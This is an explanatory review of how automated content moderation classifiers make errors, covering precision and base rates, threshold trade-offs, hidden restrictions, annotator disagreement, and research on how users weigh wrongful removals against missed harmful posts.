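# How people react to mistakes by automated content moderation, and what error rates they accept

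## How moderation classifiers make mistakes, and who notices them

In automated content moderation, software decides which posts, comments, accounts and requests an online service allows. Social networks use it to remove or hide posts, news sites use it to screen reader comments, and AI companies use it to refuse some requests to their assistants. Most of these systems use classifiers, which are programs that score how likely an item is to belong to a category, such as hate speech, and trigger an action above a set score. Classifiers can mistakenly block harmless material or let harmful material through.

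A Dutch court case began when X's automated moderation restricted an account by mistake. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, criticized a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material in a post on X. The post linked to a news article containing the words "child porn", according to Out-Law News, a legal news service, and X's automated system flagged it as possible child exploitation. X then dropped Mekić's whole account from its search suggestions without telling him, and he learned of it from other users who had trouble finding him. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) recounts that X answered his emails after a month with a general statement about its automated mechanisms. Its lawyers did not confirm until January 2024 that his post had set off a restriction, which X had by then reversed. *District Court of Amsterdam rules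 that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that the court found in July 2024 that X had broken EU law by hiding the account without telling him, and awarded him the $1.87 in subscription fees he had asked for.

### Score, threshold and action

The classifier gives each item a score, say between 0 and 1. The service's operator chooses the threshold above which the system acts and the action it takes, such as removing the post, hiding it, holding it for a human reviewer, suspending the account, or refusing the request. A score of 0.7 can therefore lead to a ban on one service and no action on another. In Mekić's case, a flag on a single post led to a restriction on his entire account, so the mistake harmed him much more than the loss of one post would have.

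A moderation decision has four possible outcomes, because an item is either harmful or harmless and the system either acts on it or does not. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are harmful (the base rate). Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones (the false-positive rate).

| | System acts | System does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts (10,000) | 9,000 correct flags | 1,000 false negatives, or misses |
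| Harmless posts (990,000) | 19,800 false positives | 970,200 correct passes |

The service can truthfully say that 98% of harmless posts pass untouched, but only 9,000 of the 28,800 posts the system flagged are harmful. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is about 31%, so a person whose post is flagged has more likely than not done nothing wrong.

The low base rate produces this result. Precision follows from three quantities:

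precision = (base rate × share caught) ÷ (base rate × share caught + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, that is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0198), or 31.25%. If 10% of posts were harmful, 83% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. If 0.1% of posts were harmful, about 4% would be. To make nine in ten flags correct at a base rate of 1%, while still catching 90% of harmful posts, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

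Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, operates somewhere near that level. Of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on the two platforms in one quarter, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share removed at under 1% and the share removed wrongly at under 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means that roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. Both measures are accurate, but errors look much rarer as a share of all content than as a share of removals. These figures cover the work of human reviewers as well as software, so they describe Meta's enforcement as a whole rather than any single classifier. Errors can also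 rise suddenly, as in late 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

An operator can reduce one kind of error without building a better classifier, by moving the threshold and accepting more of the other kind. Suppose that in the worked example a higher threshold catches 70% of harmful posts and flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Wrongful flags fall from 19,800 to 4,950 and precision rises to about 59%, but misses triple to 3,000. (Which of these settings is better depends on what each error costs, and the arithmetic is silent on that.)

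The balance between catching more violations and making fewer wrong flags can shift without anyone choosing it. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, had the language model GPT-3.5 imitate the volunteer moderators of 95 communities (subreddits) on the discussion site Reddit. In the median community, the March 2023 version caught 63% of the comments that moderators had removed, and 75% of its flags were right. The June version, given the same instructions and comments, caught 40%, and 83% of its flags were right. Kumar and colleagues could not tell why the model had changed.

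Their test set was also half removed comments and half acceptable ones. Those June figures imply that the model flagged about 8% of the acceptable comments. If only 1% of comments warranted removal, roughly one in twenty of such a model's flags would be correct. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but precision figures from balanced test sets still need to be adjusted for the actual share of comments that warrant removal.

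Meta deliberately made a larger trade-off of this kind. In January 2025 it announced steps to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, and by August it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Meanwhile, violent content and harassment rose on Facebook, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes. Removals for hateful content fell to their lowest level since 2018. Meta also changed its policies and gave up much of its proactive enforcement at the same time, so these results are a poor measure of the effect of a threshold alone.

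### Who is in a position to notice

Different people experience the two kinds of error. When a platform removes a harmless post and tells the user who wrote it, that user knows about the removal, but readers notice at most that a post is missing. When the platform misses a harmful post, readers see it, and so does the person it targets, who may be the only one hurt. Whoever wrote it has no reason to report the mistake. The difference is greater with an AI assistant, because someone whose innocent request is refused sees the refusal at once, while someone who gets dangerous help keeps quiet about it.

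Mistakes are harder to notice when platforms hide posts. Platforms increasingly leave a borderline post up but show it to fewer people, usually without telling the author or viewers, as *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) explains. If the post was harmless, quite possibly nobody notices the error, because the author still sees the post in its usual place and the readers who would have liked it do not know it exists.

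Users have to guess whether a hidden restriction applies to their account. In a 2022 survey cited in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), they most often diagnosed one from a drop in engagement (44%), followed by looking for their posts from a second account (42%). Checking from a second account is a reasonable test for some restrictions, but a drop in engagement is weak evidence because audiences lose interest for many reasons. Even so, interview studies find users who treat a gap in view counts as proof. Some people blame a classifier that didn't act on their posts, while others blame themselves for what a classifier did.

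In *Instagram thinks I'm doing meth*, the writer Jo Elvin (2026) describes how views of her Instagram Stories fell from at least 10,000 to around 800. She thought she had become boring until she asked Meta's AI help tool, which reported that Instagram had restricted her account for a Story promoting drug use. The Story was a 2017 joke about menthol crystals and blocked sinuses. She had lost reach, and probably an advertiser, before she knew there was anything to dispute.

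In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users when and why they restrict the visibility of their content. X broke this rule, among others, in Mekić's case. In 2024, Leerssen saw a serious lack of compliance across major platforms. He also pointed out that Mekić was lucky because his restriction was easy to test by typing his name into the search box and seeing whether it came up. Users whose posts are ranked lower in a recommendation feed can't check this way.

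A fall in appeals may mean that the classifier has improved or that its errors have become harder to see. If the system in the worked example removes the 19,800 harmless posts and notifies each author, some of them will complain to the operator, but almost nobody will complain if it demotes the same posts without telling them, even though the number of false positives is the same.

Platforms can estimate errors without waiting for complaints by having people check samples, but they measure the two kinds of error in different units. Precision is the share of items the platform acted on that did violate its rules. For violating content that gets through, Meta uses prevalence, which its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines as the percentage of times that people see violating content. In the second quarter of 2026, prevalence was 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content on Facebook.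 Because prevalence measures what remains after enforcement, weighted by views, it is not the base rate in the formula above, and comparing it with precision does not show which error is more common.

### When people disagree about what counts as an error

Every figure so far depends on each post having a correct label, but people have to assign that label, and they often disagree. Meta estimates its precision by having reviewers relabel samples of the content it has acted on. When two reviewers disagree, a third breaks the tie, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). The estimate then treats the majority's label as correct, even though one reviewer disagreed.

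*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined a widely used collection of posts that three paid annotators had each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Three classifiers trained on these labels in different ways matched the majority label on about 80% of the posts where annotators agreed, but on only 55–58% of those where they disagreed.

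Carelessness could explain some of that disagreement, so Muhumuza and colleagues looked at the words annotators had highlighted as reasons for their labels. They focused on posts that every annotator found offensive but only some found hateful. Among pairs who labelled these posts differently, 58% had highlighted largely the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. These pairs disagreed about whether much the same wording amounted to hatred. With three annotators per post, though, it is impossible to be sure which individual disagreements came from conviction and which from inattention.

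Some apparent disagreement between annotators disappears when they review their answers. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic reasoning, annotators reviewed the points where their answers differed. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Once they had corrected slips and no longer counted compatible answers as disagreements, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were differences of interpretation, in which annotators accepted the other reading as valid.

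Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) note in *What Majority Labels Hide* that when annotators split two to one, a model that agrees with the third annotator is scored as wrong. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had native speakers of each dialect label them for sexism. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and a group of smaller models trained for the task reached fairly similar overall scores, but GPT-5.6 Terra over-flagged material such as religious advice on modest dress, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. A community that regards such advice as ordinary piety would see many false positives from GPT-5.6 Terra and very few from the smaller models.

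People who enforce the same rules in the same community also overrule each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 subreddits, covering five years up to November 2022. Each entry records a human moderator or a bot approving or removing something. Entries counted as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposing actions on the same item. About one entry in seven (13.54%) was disputed, and 46% of those involved a bot. Because a dispute takes at least two entries, the share of individual comments in dispute is probably lower.

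In most disputes involving bots, a bot removed content and a human then approved it. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the content 95% of the time, whereas humans who acted first approved it 69% of the time. In 93% of the sequences that began with a bot and ended with a human, a human's approval directly followed a bot's removal. Alipour and colleagues also report that 87% of disputes ran from bot to human, but this is inconsistent with their finding that 54% of disputed cases involved only humans. "Almost half" is the safer figure for the share of disputes that involved bots.

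Many of the reversed removals were obvious mistakes. A filter for racism matched "europoor" in a comment about body fat, and a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren" in "entrenched". Alipour and colleagues tested how well a comment's wording predicted the moderators' final decision. They found that disputes with a bot were easier to predict than undisputed human decisions, while disputes among humans were harder. The "gray area" therefore includes many mistakes that almost anyone would correct and fewer cases on which reasonable people disagree.

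The sample leans towards political and controversial communities that volunteered to publish their logs. Many of the bots were keyword filters, which are much cruder than current classifiers. Some reversals were routine, such as when moderators took down a whole thread and later put it back.

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared the decisions of ordinary users, whose posts are at stake, with those of the people and software that had moderated the same material. It used ten comments from AOL's comment sections, which run on OpenWeb's software, with two each for violence, doxxing (exposing someone's private details), hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks. OpenWeb's system and a paid professional had already ruled on each comment. In a later survey, 863 registered users saw only the text and chose whether to leave it up or remove it, making 8,588 decisions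 in total.

| | Share published | Agreement with users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 66% | |
| OpenWeb's AI system | 70% | 65% |
| Professional moderators | 50% | 54% |

Users' decisions appear closer to the AI system's than to the professionals'. Individually, 523 users agreed more with the AI system and 118 agreed more with the professionals. Much of this closeness arises because users and the AI system were both lenient. If both had published comments at random at the rates in the table, they would have agreed 56% of the time, so their actual agreement of 65% is modestly better than chance. Chance agreement between users and professionals is 50%. The AI system's decisions to publish were also provisional, because the published comments were sent to a human for checking.

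Users explained 38% of their votes to publish by saying that the comment was not toxic. For another 35%, they gave some version of "toxic but not enough to justify removal". If a system had removed a comment from this second group, its operator would have recorded a correct flag, but many readers would have called the removal a mistake.

Barnoy's study shows that a user who protests a removal may be disputing the label, the threshold or the penalty, so a count of complaints mixes the three. The study used ten comments without any surrounding conversation, which is not enough to establish how people judge whole categories of speech. Its respondents were also volunteers in a survey that OpenWeb itself ran.

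### Four kinds of silence

Operators see no protest over most wrongful flags. At least four different states of mind produce this silence, so it doesn't necessarily mean that users tolerate the mistakes.

A person may be unaware that anything happened. A person may forgive: know of the error, judge it to be one, and go on trusting or using the system without lasting resentment. Errors may have become normal to someone, an ordinary feature of the service that calls for no response, like a lift that sometimes stops at the wrong floor. Or a person may be resigned, still thinking the error wrong but no longer objecting because objecting seems useless. (Some silent people, of course, simply agree with the flag.)

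The same person can pass through several of these within days. Elvin was unaware of the restriction for weeks. When she learned of it, she objected through an appeal form whose options all assumed she had broken a rule. Instagram lifted the restriction about four hours later. She then called the affair quite funny and no huge deal, which sounds like forgiveness. She also sent Meta a complaint and decided against joking about it on Instagram for fear of setting off the system again, a decision that looks the same as contentment to Meta.

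To tell these states apart, researchers need separate measures of what people know, what they judge and what they feel. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a survey that partly did this. Of 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed, 18% thought the removal appropriate, 37% did not understand the reason for it and 29% were frustrated. Surveys alone cannot identify people who are unaware of a mistake, so researchers also need the platform's logs to compare what happened to an account with what its owner believes happened.

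Experiments could go further, because the four states predict different reactions to a change in circumstances.

| State | Knows of the error | Still thinks it wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | No | Has not had to judge | Telling people about the error changes their trust or their behaviour |
| Forgiveness | Yes | Yes | Trust holds or recovers, and resentment fades, while people remain free to leave |
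| Normalisation | Yes, at least in general | Seldom asks | People can describe the errors, but an easy appeal draws little interest |
| Resignation | Yes | Yes | Objections rise once an appeal is cheap and visibly works |

A platform could test for resignation by giving a random half of affected users a one-click appeal and showing them how often such appeals succeed. If objections rise sharply, the earlier silence was not consent. It could test for unawareness by notifying a random half of affected users. Testing for forgiveness requires measuring trust both before and after the error, since someone who expected little from the system may have no trust to withdraw.

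Without such evidence, a log of reversals isn't enough to tell why moderators leave a filter's removals in place. Alipour and colleagues noticed that in some political subreddits a filter removed comments for words like "idiot", even when commenters were describing themselves, and that human moderators rarely reversed the removals. They attributed this to differing cultures of curation and due process. The moderators may have become used to the filter, wanted it that strict, or never looked at what it removed.

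Users who resent an error enough to close their accounts drop out of later surveys and file no more appeals, so the average attitude among those who remain becomes milder even though nobody has changed their mind. A study of tolerance therefore has to follow everyone the system wrongly flagged, including those who quit.

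## How people weigh wrongful blocks against missed harm

In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) showed people both kinds of error in hate speech moderation and asked about them directly to learn which they minded more. The researchers needed a number for how good or bad users consider each outcome so they could work out when a classifier should decide about a post by itself and when it should pass the post to a human moderator.

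### Scoring a platform's decisions

The study had 160 participants, 24 in a pilot and 136 in the main survey, all regular social media users. Each person in the main survey saw 40 tweets, half of them hateful, and learned what an invented platform called SocialNet had done with each. Eight tweets illustrated each of five outcomes: a correct flag, a correct pass, a wrongful flag, a miss, and an uncertain case that the software left to a human. Participants said whether they found the tweet hateful, whether they agreed with SocialNet's decision, and how strongly.

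For that last question, half of them used magnitude estimation, a method from the psychology of perception. A listener who finds one sound twice as loud as another gives it a number twice as large, and may use any positive numbers. Lammerts and colleagues needed these ratios to tell whether people consider a miss slightly worse than a wrongful flag or five times worse, whereas an ordinary scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" only puts answers in order. They counted disagreement as negative and neutrality as zero, divided each person's numbers by that person's largest, and multiplied by 100. A score of −50 means disagreement half as strong as the strongest reaction the person reported anywhere in the survey.

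The other half used a slider from 1 to 100. For both groups, the researchers took the median answer for each tweet and averaged the eight medians for each outcome.

| Outcome | Magnitude estimation | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pass | +36.32 | +86.31 |
| Correct flag | +18.15 | +77.00 |
| Handing over to a human | −4.82 | −16.37 |
| Wrongful flag | −16.69 | −51.00 |
| Miss | −28.08 | −62.43 |

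On both scales, participants objected more to misses than to wrongful flags, by a factor of about 1.7 on the first and 1.2 on the second. Lammerts and colleagues noted that misses have the larger negative value, but in the same sentence they concluded that users seem more troubled when a platform moderates a harmless post. They explained this conclusion with the legal maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. The version in the conference proceedings has the same table and passage. Anyone who cites the study as evidence that users would rather put up with hate speech than see innocent people punished is relying on that passage, which the data contradict.

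The magnitude scores come from only 68 people and eight tweets per outcome. Participants who used magnitude estimation agreed closely about how bad the misses were (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less about the wrongful flags (0.39). Those who used the slider agreed poorly about both (0.14 for misses and 0.07 for wrongful flags). The five outcomes rank in the same order on both scales, which makes the ranking more credible, but the exact ratio between the two errors could easily differ with other tweets.

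The design also made a wrongful flag look mild. In the pilot, SocialNet removed the posts it flagged. Participants' scores varied widely, and the researchers suspected that removal was too controversial, so in the main survey SocialNet only ranked flagged posts lower in the feed. The survey told participants that a wrongly flagged post would have trouble reaching its author's followers, and that a missed one could harm the people who saw it. One of the missed tweets expressed a wish to rape a woman, and one of the wrongly flagged tweets was a garbled complaint about an immigration meeting in Ottawa. Most people would probably object more to missing the first tweet than to flagging the second, whatever they think about moderation in general.

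The scores measure how much bystanders agreed with a decision. Participants took the role of someone reading the feed, not someone whose post was demoted or who was the target of a hateful post, so none of them experienced either error in the survey.

### From single decisions to a whole filter

Multiplying each score by the number of posts it applies to gives a rough value for an entire filter. At the rates of the worked example above, 1,000 posts produce 9 correct flags, 970.2 correct passes, 19.8 wrongful flags and 1 miss. With the magnitude scores, the total is:

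(9 × 18.15) + (970.2 × 36.32) − (19.8 × 16.69) − (1 × 28.08) ≈ +35,042

Some 35,238 points of that total come from harmless posts that the filter left alone, which many users would say is the least they can expect. If correct decisions earn nothing, only the errors count, and the total is about −359. Whether someone sees the filter as a great benefit or a small nuisance therefore depends on whether they give it credit for correct decisions.

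Neither total shows whether the filter is worth having, because the harmless posts would have stayed up without it too. Leaving everything up produces 990 correct passes and 10 misses, for a score of about +35,676. The filter scores about 634 points lower. Each harmful post it catches raises the score by 46.23 (from −28.08 to +18.15), while each harmless post it flags lowers the score by 53.01 (from +36.32 to −16.69). Because harmful posts are so rare, the filter flags more than twice as many harmless posts as harmful ones.

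The higher threshold from the same example, which makes fewer wrongful flags but more misses, does better than no filter on both ways of counting:

| Per 1,000 posts | Correct decisions credited | Only errors counted |
|---|---|---|
| Filter at the original threshold | +35,042 | −359 |
| Filter at the higher threshold | +35,737 | −167 |
| No filter | +35,676 | −281 |

These scores are evidence against a filter that flags as freely as the first one, but not against filtering in general. The first filter also scores about 1,464 points worse than no filter on the slider scale.

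The severity of a miss makes a large difference. If correct decisions are credited, people would have to mind each miss about 3.5 times as much as these participants did for the original filter to break even. If only errors count, they would have to mind each miss just 31% more. A factor of 3.5 is high for a rude remark but may be far too low for a credible threat or instructions for a weapon, so an operator cannot apply a score for misses in one category of harm to another.

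Adding up scores like this requires strong assumptions. It gives the nine-hundredth correct pass the same value as the first, and it counts a miss once whether ten people see it or a million. It also assumes that people value a post the filter has checked and passed exactly as much as an unchecked post. The totals are useful mainly for showing how much the result depends on the baseline.

Lammerts and colleagues found the same dependence when they asked how many decisions a classifier should hand to human moderators. Handing over a post scores −4.82, because the post stays visible for up to 24 hours while it waits for a moderator, so it is worthwhile only when the classifier's own decision would score worse on average. If correct decisions earn their full credit, the classifier's decision scores better than −4.82 once its confidence exceeds about 34% for a flag or 36% for a pass. A classifier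 choosing between two answers always has at least 50% confidence in the one it chooses, so it should hardly ever hand over a post. If correct decisions earn no credit, the thresholds rise to about 71% for a flag and 83% for a pass.

They tried this on three hate speech classifiers, all primitive by current standards. On tweets like those in their training data, the classifiers were right about 85% of the time, and on tweets from another collection, 62–64% of the time. The best share of decisions to hand over was:

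| | Familiar tweets | Unfamiliar tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions credited | 0% | 0–4% |
| Correct decisions earn nothing | 20–32% | 98–99.6% |

So on unfamiliar tweets, the classifier should decide nearly everything under one way of counting and practically nothing under the other. Lammerts and colleagues favour the second way because they think limiting harm matters more than earning credit for correct decisions. That position is reasonable, but it did not come from the participants, who gave correct decisions higher marks than they took off for errors. The calculation also leaves out what human review costs the platform and how reading hate speech all day affects moderators.

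### The cost of putting an error right

Whether people give credit for correct decisions probably depends on what they expected, and which errors annoy them depends on what they have to do next. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett tested both ideas in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), using an email assistant that highlighted sentences it classified as meeting requests. Clicking a highlight added the meeting to the user's calendar.

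Kocielnik and colleagues built two versions of a system that each handled 20 emails and got exactly half of them wrong. The first made 8 false positives and 2 misses, and the second made 2 false positives and 8 misses. The researchers expected people to prefer the second, in line with a common belief among designers that false positives do more damage because users see them. But among the 325 participants who passed the attention checks, the first version had a higher average acceptance score, at 5.65 on a seven-point scale against 5.12 for the second. Participants also judged it to be about 13 percentage points more accurate, even though the two were equally accurate.

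Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to the effort of recovering from each type of error. People can dismiss a needless highlight at a glance, but when a request is missed they have to read the email closely and enter the date and time by hand. The mix of emails may also have contributed. The error counts imply that 7 of the 20 emails contained a meeting request with the first version, compared with 13 with the second. People using the second version therefore had more meetings to arrange as well as less help, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of error type.

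The same experiment tested ways of lowering expectations. Participants initially expected the assistant to be around 75% accurate. Before the task, some saw a gauge showing that it was 50% accurate, some saw examples of how it reached its decisions, and some got a slider for choosing between more and fewer detections. With the version prone to misses, acceptance averaged 5.23 among participants who got one of these preparations and 4.56 among those who got none. Preparation made no clear difference with the version prone to false positives, which had roughly met expectations without it.

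The slider helped even though the researchers had chosen the assistant's errors in advance, which suggests that a feeling of control can reduce disappointment even when the product does not improve. The evidence that preparing users helps is weaker than the evidence from comparing the two versions. Only 23 people used the miss-prone version without preparation, and when Kocielnik and colleagues pooled both versions, the benefit of preparation was too small to distinguish from chance.

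In content moderation, someone who comes across a nasty post can often scroll past it, while someone whose post was wrongly removed has to find out why, appeal and wait. If only effort mattered, most users should mind wrongful flags more than misses, but most participants told Lammerts and colleagues the opposite. Those participants had nothing to recover from, though, because they had lost no posts of their own and could still find the demoted tweets by scrolling down. The effort argument also fails for people who are threatened or doxxed, since scrolling past the post does not undo the damage.

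How serious an error is depends partly on what the system does after a flag, even when the classifier stays the same. Kay, Patel and Kientz, in *How Good is 85%?* (2015), asked people to imagine a home alarm that recognises members of the household and reacts when a stranger comes in alone. One version texts the owner, and the other calls the police. The 24 people assigned to this comparison rated the alarm at 16 combinations of precision and share of intruders caught. Kay and colleagues used the ratings to estimate how much weight people put on precision, where 0 means that only catching intruders matters and 1 means that only avoiding false alarms does. The estimate was 0.42 for the alarm that texts the owner and 0.53 for the one that calls the police.

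With so few participants, the difference between the two is only just distinguishable from zero. It is also to be expected, since a mistaken police visit is much more disruptive than a mistaken text. For the same reason, a moderation classifier that closes accounts could need a quite different threshold from one that adds warning labels, even if their error rates are identical.

### How much removal people ask for

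Larger surveys appear to show strong support for removal. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports a late-2021 survey in which 2,564 Americans each judged 16 cases of an account posting misinformation. The researchers randomly varied the topic, who had posted it, the account's number of followers, whether it was a repeat offence and the harm that followed. Respondents chose to remove the posts in 58% of cases about climate change denial, 66% about vaccines, 69% about election denial and 71% about Holocaust denial.

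Respondents evidently wanted stronger grounds for suspending an account than for removing a post. A warning was the most common choice for the account on all four topics, and the share who wanted a temporary or indefinite suspension ranged from 35% for climate change denial to 51% for Holocaust denial. Severe consequences, such as deaths, made respondents 9 percentage points more likely to remove the posts and 19 points more likely to suspend the account. A repeat offence added 4 points for removal and 17 for suspension.

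These answers are weak evidence of how many wrongful removals people would tolerate. Kozyreva and colleagues told respondents that the posts were false or misleading, so respondents didn't have to consider that the platform might be mistaken. Someone's support for removing Holocaust denial doesn't show how many history lessons they would accept a classifier removing by mistake.

Demand for removal looks much weaker when the subject is offensive speech. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments on incivility, intolerance and violent threats. The main result is the title of de Kleer's summary, *Americans Show Little Support for Content Moderation of Toxic Speech*. Similarly, Barnoy's commenters kept two-thirds of the uncivil comments they saw. Part of the gap between these findings and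 those of Kozyreva and colleagues must come from severity, since the misinformation cases often involved a riot or a death, which is more serious than an insult.

However, how severe a comment seems depends partly on who is judging it. Barnoy's respondents voted to keep 54% of the hate speech but 84% of the doxxing, even though doxxing can put its victim in physical danger. Without the context, they may not have recognised what the comments exposed. The particular comment mattered as much as the category. Respondents kept one of the two violent comments 82% of the time and the other 51% of the time, a difference that would be missed by asking about "violent content" in general.

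People can show limited demand for removal and still want moderation. *What People Want from Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the public does not share the approach of the owners who have loosened their platforms' rules. Three of the four researchers also worked on the 2024 experiments. Many people may want platforms to do something short of deletion, which would reconcile the two positions.

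Studies that offer options milder than removal support that reading. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023) collected 54 ratings for each of 368 news articles, many of them dubious. Raters had to look for evidence about each article elsewhere before saying whether platforms should label it, show it to fewer people or remove it. Labels had majority support for the most articles, and removal for the fewest. In *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search*, Urman, Hannak and Makhortykh (2023) asked 398 American adults about misleading or offensive search results. Here too, informing users had the most support and removing results the least.

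When a survey offers only "remove" and "do nothing", people who would have preferred a label therefore have to choose one of the two. In the cases designed by Kozyreva and colleagues, the alternative to removing the posts was to do nothing, which sounds negligent when people have died. In Barnoy's survey, the alternative was to leave the comment on the website as it was, which sounds more like ordinary restraint. No experiment here isolates the effect of that wording, but it would push the results in the direction they went.

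Agreement was limited even for milder options. On 146 of the 368 articles, between 30% and 70% of raters wanted a label, so at least 30% would have disagreed with the platform's decision whether or not it applied one.

### Whose post it is, and who has to read it

People's views about an error also depend on whose side it hurts. In the study by Atreja and colleagues, liberal and conservative majorities wanted action on about the same number of articles, but conservatives wanted somewhat more action against liberal sources, and liberals somewhat more against conservative ones. In the study by Kozyreva and colleagues, Democrats mostly chose removal, while Republicans were nearly evenly split on three of the four topics and mostly chose to do nothing about climate change denial. The account's political leaning made little difference to respondents' decisions, but the topics had political associations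 of their own, and respondents may have reacted to those.

Demographic groups also differ in how often they want comments removed. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) analysed the judgments of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. It compared different groups' judgments of the same comments, allowing for age, education and politics. The estimated chance of wanting a comment removed was 33% for women and 30% for men, and 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 31% for others. It was 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents.

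These gaps are modest, but they can add up when some people's judgments decide what is removed for everyone. Chen and Lee simulated moderation by repeatedly drawing teams of 20 from their respondents and letting one randomly chosen team member decide on each comment. Moderation removed 22.5% of the toxicity that women perceived in the comments when the pools were 10% male, but only 12% when they were 90% male. Black respondents got the least protection of any racial group in every pool modelled on a real population, including one that matched the United States as a whole.

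This simulation doesn't match any platform exactly, but it shows a weakness in any single score for a miss. The −28.08 that Lammerts and colleagues report comes from median answers, which barely change when a minority finds certain misses far worse than everyone else does. That minority may include the people the missed posts attack.

Averages also hide the people whom enforcement harms. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* describes a survey in which 11% of respondents had had an account suspended under rules about self-harm. Of those, 76% said the suspension was harmful or extremely harmful to them at the time, and only 34% had received a clear explanation. Some of the suspensions were presumably correct under the platforms' rules, so the 76% does not measure false positives, but it does show how much a suspension can harm the person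 who receives it. If the survey had asked all respondents whether they agreed with such suspensions, the roughly 500 people who had been suspended would have been outnumbered about eight to one.

Nearly all of these answers concern imaginary decisions, and people react differently to systems they really use. Kay and colleagues tested this by asking 22 people in Seattle to rate the rain predictions of their own weather apps, and then to rate the same kind of app at various invented levels of accuracy. At equal accuracy, people were happier with the real apps than with the imaginary ones. Their ratings of the real apps also varied less with accuracy than their hypothetical answers implied. When asked directly, 88% said that unforecast rain was worse than forecast rain that never came.

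If the same holds for moderation, surveys exaggerate how strongly users would respond to a small change in error rates. But the comparison rests on 22 people and leaves out anyone who had already given up on a bad weather app. A wrong forecast also affects everyone in the city alike, whereas a wrongful ban affects only the person banned.

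## Why a machine's mistake is judged differently from a person's

When a harmless post is removed, its author may judge the mistake differently depending on whether a human moderator misread the post or a classifier flagged it, even though the loss is the same. People might excuse software's errors more readily because software can't hold a grudge or have a bad day. Or they might think the platform should never have left the decision to software, because a moderator can recognise a joke or a quotation.

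*Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) distinguishes two mental shortcuts. Some people assume machines are more accurate and precise than humans (the positive machine heuristic), and others assume machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgements (the negative machine heuristic). People who distrust other humans tend to think better of machines. Political ideology and fear of AI also help predict which assumption someone makes. People who think highly of machines won't necessarily be lenient about their mistakes, because someone who expects accuracy is more likely to be disappointed.

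### Losing confidence in an algorithm

In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) define algorithm aversion as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers over algorithms, even though algorithms generally do better. In softer forms, people prefer humans without clear evidence about which does better. By the strict definition, an objection to a moderation classifier is algorithm aversion only if the classifier outperforms the human alternative, and few users can know whether it does.

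*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments, five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used real application data to predict past students' percentile rank among their classmates. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions for 15 students and how those students had actually ranked. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, with a $1 bonus for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

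People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet even they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results. In one of the four studies that made this comparison, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but it was clear in a replication with 1,036 people. The effect persisted in a task where people made nearly twice as much error as the model. It also persisted when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so pride in one's own judgement does not fully explain it.

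Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in algorithms more quickly than in humans who make the same mistake. In the first study, participants who had seen no predictions rated their confidence at 3.04 out of 5 for the model and 2.70 for themselves. Those who had seen both the model's predictions and their own rated the model at 2.63 and themselves at 2.66. Participants already knew that they were fallible, so they learned little from their own errors and more from the model's. It was reasonable for them to lose some confidence in the model, but betting on the weaker forecaster after seeing both is harder to defend.

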